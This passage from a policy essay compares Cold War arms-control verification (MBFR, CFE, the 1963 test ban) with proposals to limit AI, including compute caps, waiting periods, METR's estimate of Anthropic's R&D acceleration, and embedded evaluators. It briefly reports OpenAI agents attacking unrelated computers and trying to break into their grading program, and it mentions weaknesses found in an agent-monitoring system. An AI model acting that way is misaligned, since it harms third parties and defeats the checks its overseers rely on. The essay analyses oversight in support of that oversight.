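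The talks did not then move forward, though they should have if Howe was right. The Pact's reply in February 1986 returned to verification measures that NATO had already rejected, according to Reagan Library (1986). In January 1987 the Soviet ambassador called the Western offer meaningless and asked for a simple agreement to cut troops without verification (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The talks closed in February 1989 without an agreement.

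This suggests that the demand for agreed data was not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one. The case doesn't settle the question, though, because NATO had only postponed the argument over data from before signature to after the first withdrawals. Its inspectors would then have tried to find the soldiers that the Pact said did not exist, so the Pact had as much reason to refuse the inspections as to refuse the figures.

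### A treaty that counted equipment

The Soviet position changed over the next three years. Gorbachev, who had taken power in March 1985, wanted to spend less on the armed forces, and in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles he accepted American inspectors on Soviet territory. In July 1988 his defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told the Pact's other defence ministers that any figures they published must be exact, because the enemy already knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. He said that figures that were too low would bring accusations of lying, and that inspectors would discover any that were too high. His remarks appear in the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988).

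The Pact published its figures in January 1989. They still differed enormously from NATO's, as Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* showed:

| | Pact forces, by the Pact | Pact forces, by NATO | NATO forces, by the Pact | NATO forces, by NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 59,470 | 51,500 | 30,690 | 16,424 |
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers | 71,560 | 43,400 | 57,060 | 14,458 |
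| Personnel | 3,573,100 | 3,090,000 | 3,660,230 | 2,213,593 |

The Pact admitted to more tanks than NATO had estimated. Its figures included light tanks and guns of 75 millimetres or more, while NATO counted only main battle tanks and guns of at least 100 millimetres. The Pact's personnel figures also included navies and air forces, which NATO left out. But this time neither side asked the other to accept its totals before they negotiated. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said "figures should not become an obstacle to politics". American officials thought the Pact's numbers were "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times article *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*.

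New talks opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989, and 22 countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on 19 November 1990. It limits five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The negotiators wrote the definitions during the talks. They counted artillery from 100 millimetres, as NATO had, and listed all of the more than 240 types of weapon that the treaty covered. They also listed vehicles that looked like troop carriers but could not carry a squad of infantry, so that inspectors would not count them by mistake.

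Combat aircraft were the hardest category to define. FAS's *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty* explains that NATO wanted to count any aircraft able to fly and drop weapons, while the Pact wanted to leave out trainers and fighters meant only for defence. The Soviet Union had also transferred 500 land-based aircraft to its navy and said the treaty did not apply to them. The negotiators covered these in a separate political declaration, which allowed each alliance 430 land-based naval aircraft on top of its ceiling.

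The treaty required the parties to exchange data at signature, as FAS's *Inspections and Verification* notes. They declared a total of 201,005 items:

| | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO declared | Warsaw Pact declared | Pact had to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
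| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 | 0 |

The Soviet figures were lower than the earlier ones, which caused another dispute. According to FAS, Soviet officials explained that since 1989 they had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and had sent another 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The treaty survived the dispute, and by the time Zellner and Dunay reviewed the results in *When the Past Meets the Future*, it had eliminated 58,000 weapons and inspectors had made about 3,000 visits.

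The negotiators left soldiers out because they still could not agree on whom to count or how to check. American officials thought counting troops might be impossible during large reorganisations. In a 1992 follow-up agreement, each country chose its own ceiling, and most chose high ones. Russia set its ceiling at 1,450,000 and later reported 818,471 soldiers, according to FAS. Every country that reported was in compliance by the November 1995 deadline, which is unsurprising given such loose limits.

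### Did the demand for data block agreement?

The CFE negotiators also needed comparable figures. During the talks, they agreed on definitions and on later inspections to check the figures, and each country was responsible for its own declaration. The MBFR negotiators, by contrast, had tried to make the two alliances endorse one figure for Pact troops before anyone could inspect them. The CFE case supports the view that comparable data can come with an agreement instead of before it.

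But the two negotiations also differed in what they counted. An inspector can measure a tank's gun and look the tank up on a list. Whether a man in uniform counts as a soldier depends on a rule about his job, and he can move to another barracks before the inspector arrives. The MBFR talks might have failed over soldiers even if agreed figures had not been demanded first, and the CFE treaty might have succeeded even if NATO had asked for figures on tanks first.

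Politics changed even more than the method did. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 soldiers without waiting for an agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Offer May Speed Conventional Arms Pact* reported that by May 1989 the Soviet Union had accepted most of NATO's positions, and that an American official said it was as if Moscow had decided that "numbers don't matter that much". Communist governments then fell across Eastern Europe, and Germany had reunified by the time the treaty was signed. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* says the outcome would have been "inconceivable" if the Cold War had not been close to its end. The Soviet government had little reason to hide how many tanks it had once it had decided to cut them.

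These cases therefore can't show that the demand for data caused the earlier failures, because no negotiation kept the politics the same and changed only whether data came first. The early work may not have been wasted, either. After fifteen years of talks in Vienna, both alliances knew which counting rules caused trouble, and this may have helped them write the CFE definitions in twenty months.

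The MBFR dispute is most relevant to AI agreements that start from what each side already has. If the United States and China agreed to freeze their stocks of AI chips, or to cut them by a fifth, they would need to know how many chips each had, and both would have a reason to misstate the number. A cap on new training runs would not require them to agree on how much compute they used for past ones. But inspectors would need to be able to count new runs directly, or the two governments could argue about each other's declarations, as the alliances did in Vienna.

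## Can a limit work without a shared capability score?

Caps on compute and limits on perplexity avoid scoring what a model can do, but both rely on another number. Governments can instead ban an activity outright, so inspectors only have to determine whether it happened. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground explosions of any size, so the countries didn't have to agree on how to measure explosive yield.

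### The 1963 test ban

The three governments began talks in 1958 to ban all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the obstacle, because seismologists could not reliably tell a small explosion from a small earthquake. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75. A deal on these lines looked possible until May, when a summit in Paris collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane.

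The alternative was to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept at most three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted seven, down from an earlier demand for twenty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed American officials had told his side three would be enough, which the Americans denied. Soviet negotiators also wanted to settle the number before discussing how inspections would work, while the Americans wanted to discuss procedures first.

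Suppose seismometers pick up 70 unexplained tremors a year, ten of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. With seven visits they would reach at least one test site 68% of the time, and with three visits 37% of the time. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 10% and 4%. Seven visits would have deterred a series of tests much better than three, but neither would have reliably caught a single test.

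Khrushchev and President John F. Kennedy ended the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, and their negotiators finished it in ten days. The treaty "banned only what could be seen", as Aditya Sinha put it in The New Indian Express. It needed no inspectors because aircraft can collect fallout from an atmospheric test far from the site.

The treaty did more for public health than for arms control. The three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, but they kept developing new warheads through underground tests for almost three more decades. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

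A similar rule for AI could forbid large training runs outside registered data centres. Inspectors would look for unregistered sites and would not have to score any model. But if the rule set no limits on what developers did inside registered sites, it would do little to restrain AI, just as the 1963 treaty did little to restrain warheads.

### Bans on a purpose

Governments have also limited what AI may do. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the Shenzhen understanding, their statement needs no capability score, but someone would still have to define human control. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation makes the final decision, but may have no time to question the recommendation. Neither government can watch the other's nuclear command, so the statement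 depends on both wanting to honor it, which they probably do.

A ban on AI-assisted work on biological weapons would be harder to enforce, because some governments might want to break it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

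AI could make such work easier to detect, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can see what users ask. It could not see what a government asks an open-weight model that runs on the government's own servers.

The ban would also need a capability test if it required developers to stop their customers from getting this kind of help. In one example from Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure consumers cannot easily get it to do so. Governments could avoid the test by requiring the same safeguards on every model, but then developers of harmless models would have to pay for them too.

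Some bans that set no numerical threshold still depend on capability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". To enforce it before anyone built such a system, officials would have to predict from a plan or a partly trained model whether people could control the result.

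### A ladder from narrow bans to a pause

Amodei set out a sequence of possible agreements with China in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He argued that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also worried by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them.

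He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies coordinate, and that the United States then seek agreements with China. Those agreements would move up through four levels. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

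The ladder goes from what is politically easiest to what is hardest. Ranked by how much the parties would have to measure, the order is different:

| Agreement | Place on Amodei's ladder | What the parties would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-assisted biological weapons | Lowest | What a laboratory was doing, and for what purpose |
| Full pause | Highest | Whether anyone is training a new frontier model |
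| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Third | How fast each side's models are improving, compared with an agreed pace, and how much of that is due to AI |

A pause would be a bigger commitment for governments than a speed limit, but it would be easier to inspect, because inspectors would only need to know whether forbidden training was taking place. They would still need a rule for which training counted, such as the low compute cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown or pause before, loosely modeled on the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It said then that leading laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American.

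Amodei models the speed limit on SALT. Sinha replies that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement, because a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. He writes that Amodei admits limits on inputs may be "gameable" but overlooks that the speed limit "requires a speedometer nobody has built". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within two days, but none of them specified a rate.

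Sinha is right about what outsiders can observe. SALT's negotiators faced a similar problem with missile accuracy, which satellites could not see, and limited launchers instead. AI negotiators could likewise limit something easier to observe. Estimating the rate from inside a company is also possible.

### METR's attempt to measure the speed

METR's staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to assess AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, the researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and training compute figures, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

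The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, a range based on judgement rather than a statistical calculation.

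METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the effects of the causes are additive, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. Staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

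If a treaty had limited progress to 1.5 times the old pace, Anthropic would have broken it by METR's estimate. But the philosopher Toby Ord noted that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. According to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he allowed for this and read the same index scores as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast as before, which would have been within the limit.

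METR's figure is probably closer to the truth. Its researchers varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models, and almost every version gave a result near two. They also say that evidence they could not publish made them take the finding more seriously. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the details were commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern would be much stronger if the details went to a rival government.

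Even full access would not settle which baseline to compare a company's speed with. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which avoids a shared scale but can treat companies unfairly. Suppose Company A used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gains 20, while Company B has gone from 20 to 30. A has doubled its pace and B has increased its pace by half, so a limit of 1.75 times the earlier pace would stop A but not B, although B is improving faster. METR warned that Anthropic's early growth might have been unusually slow. A limit in points per year would treat A and B alike, but only if both used the same index, and that index would be a shared capability score.

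The index may also be a poor guide to real work, because it favours tasks that a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in practice. METR also considered that its index might sometimes grow more slowly than AI's real effects.

The study also took 11 weeks. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made progress in that time that used to take about five months. A government could reasonably use such an estimate to decide when to look more closely at a company, or to call for talks if the pace reached, say, five times the old one. A treaty could not base a cap on it, because public evidence could not settle a dispute over any limit between about 1.3 and 3 times the old pace.

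### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a way to slow self-improvement without measuring its speed. It lists five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The limit would take the form of a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new model to improve later frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

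Anthropic has itself adopted a 14-day version, which it may lengthen, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A waiting period usually slows development by less than its full length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Let w be the wait in days and r the speed of research with the old model as a fraction of its speed with the new one. The next model then arrives later by

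delay = w × (1 − r)

provided that the old model can't finish the work before the wait ends.

| Speed with the old model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of speed with the new one | 1.4 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| 75% | 3.5 days | 15 days | 22.5 days |
| 50% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 25% | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

The delay is longest when the new model is a big improvement, which is when people most need time to study it. Nobody has to measure the improvement for the rule to work this way. On these figures, Anthropic's 14 days would hardly slow the company down, though they would stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. A 90-day wait would have mattered more. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own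 development?*, so with that wait the first could not have helped with research until around the time the last was finished.

Any country can easily count calendar days, but someone must decide which models have to wait. Anthropic's rule covers any newly trained model "that advances the frontier", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost and a weak source for the exact wording. Diario TI describes the proposed law as applying to a "much more capable" model. Applying either phrase requires a capability test, and the kind of test depends on what the new model must outperform.

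If the frontier is the developer's own best model, the developer can compare each new model with it using its own tests, and the scores don't have to be comparable with other companies' scores. If the frontier is the best model in the world, the developer needs scores that are comparable across companies, including for models that rivals have not released. Under that second definition, a company in third place could start using each new model immediately until it caught up. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are usually up to a year behind, Chinese companies would rarely have to wait under an agreement between the United States and China.

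A rule that covers only "much more capable" models also gives companies a reason to improve in small steps. Suppose the rule applies to any model at least 10 points better than the previous one, and a company builds three models, each 6 points better than the one before. None of them has to wait, although the third is 18 points better than the starting model. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The second new model would then be 12 points ahead and would have to wait.

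They could also avoid testing by making every new model wait, but they would have to define "new". Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training. If every adjustment started a new wait, companies might never get to use their latest models for research. If no adjustment did, a company could leave most of the improvement until after the wait. The best compromise may be to restart the wait after a fixed amount of further training compute, which requires a rule for counting compute but no capability score.

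Inspectors would also have to check how a waiting model was being used. Access records could show which teams had used it, but a tool that speeds up safety experiments may speed up other research too. Someone inside the company would therefore have to judge whether each project qualified for the safety exemption.

Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier, depends much more on capability scores. He would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He proposed no specific thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them. The agency would need to measure safety as well as capability.

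### Evaluators inside the companies

A government can also regulate how companies work and judge each one by its own evidence. Amodei wants embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's, to check whether a company keeps its promises. They can do this "at the level of nuts and bolts", he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An evaluator can check whether a company monitors its agents, or kept a model away from research for 14 days, without knowing how the model compares with a competitor's.

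Evaluators can also judge a company's argument that its models are safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

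Such reviews depend on what the company lets reviewers see. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to an Associated Press story on KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone with only the public version would not have known this.

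thezvi doubts that a law could make such reports hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies may write one document for the law and another for real use. He also says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

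Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sinha objects that bank examiners work for the supervisor, while an AI company invites and contracts its own evaluators and keeps the power to redact. He also reports a complaint by the investor David Sacks that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, but it accepts free access to their models. A government could answer much of this objection by choosing the evaluators itself and giving them the right to publish or report to officials without the company's consent.

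Incident reports need no capability score either, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies. Suppose Company A monitors 90% of what its agents do and reports nine incidents, while Company B monitors 10% and reports two. If incidents are equally common in the unmonitored work, A had about ten and B about twenty, although B's record looks better. A limit on the number of reported incidents would therefore reward companies for monitoring less. Requiring companies to report each incident and explain its cause would not depend on comparable totals, but evaluators would still have to check how much each company monitors.

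Rival governments would find it hardest to copy the evaluators' access. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other's staff free access to its leading AI company, and each would doubt evaluators the other appointed. They could start by having each side's evaluators report whether a company had refused them access or removed evidence from their findings. METR negotiated the right to disclose both at Anthropic, so the public knows that most of METR's best evidence is missing from its findings.
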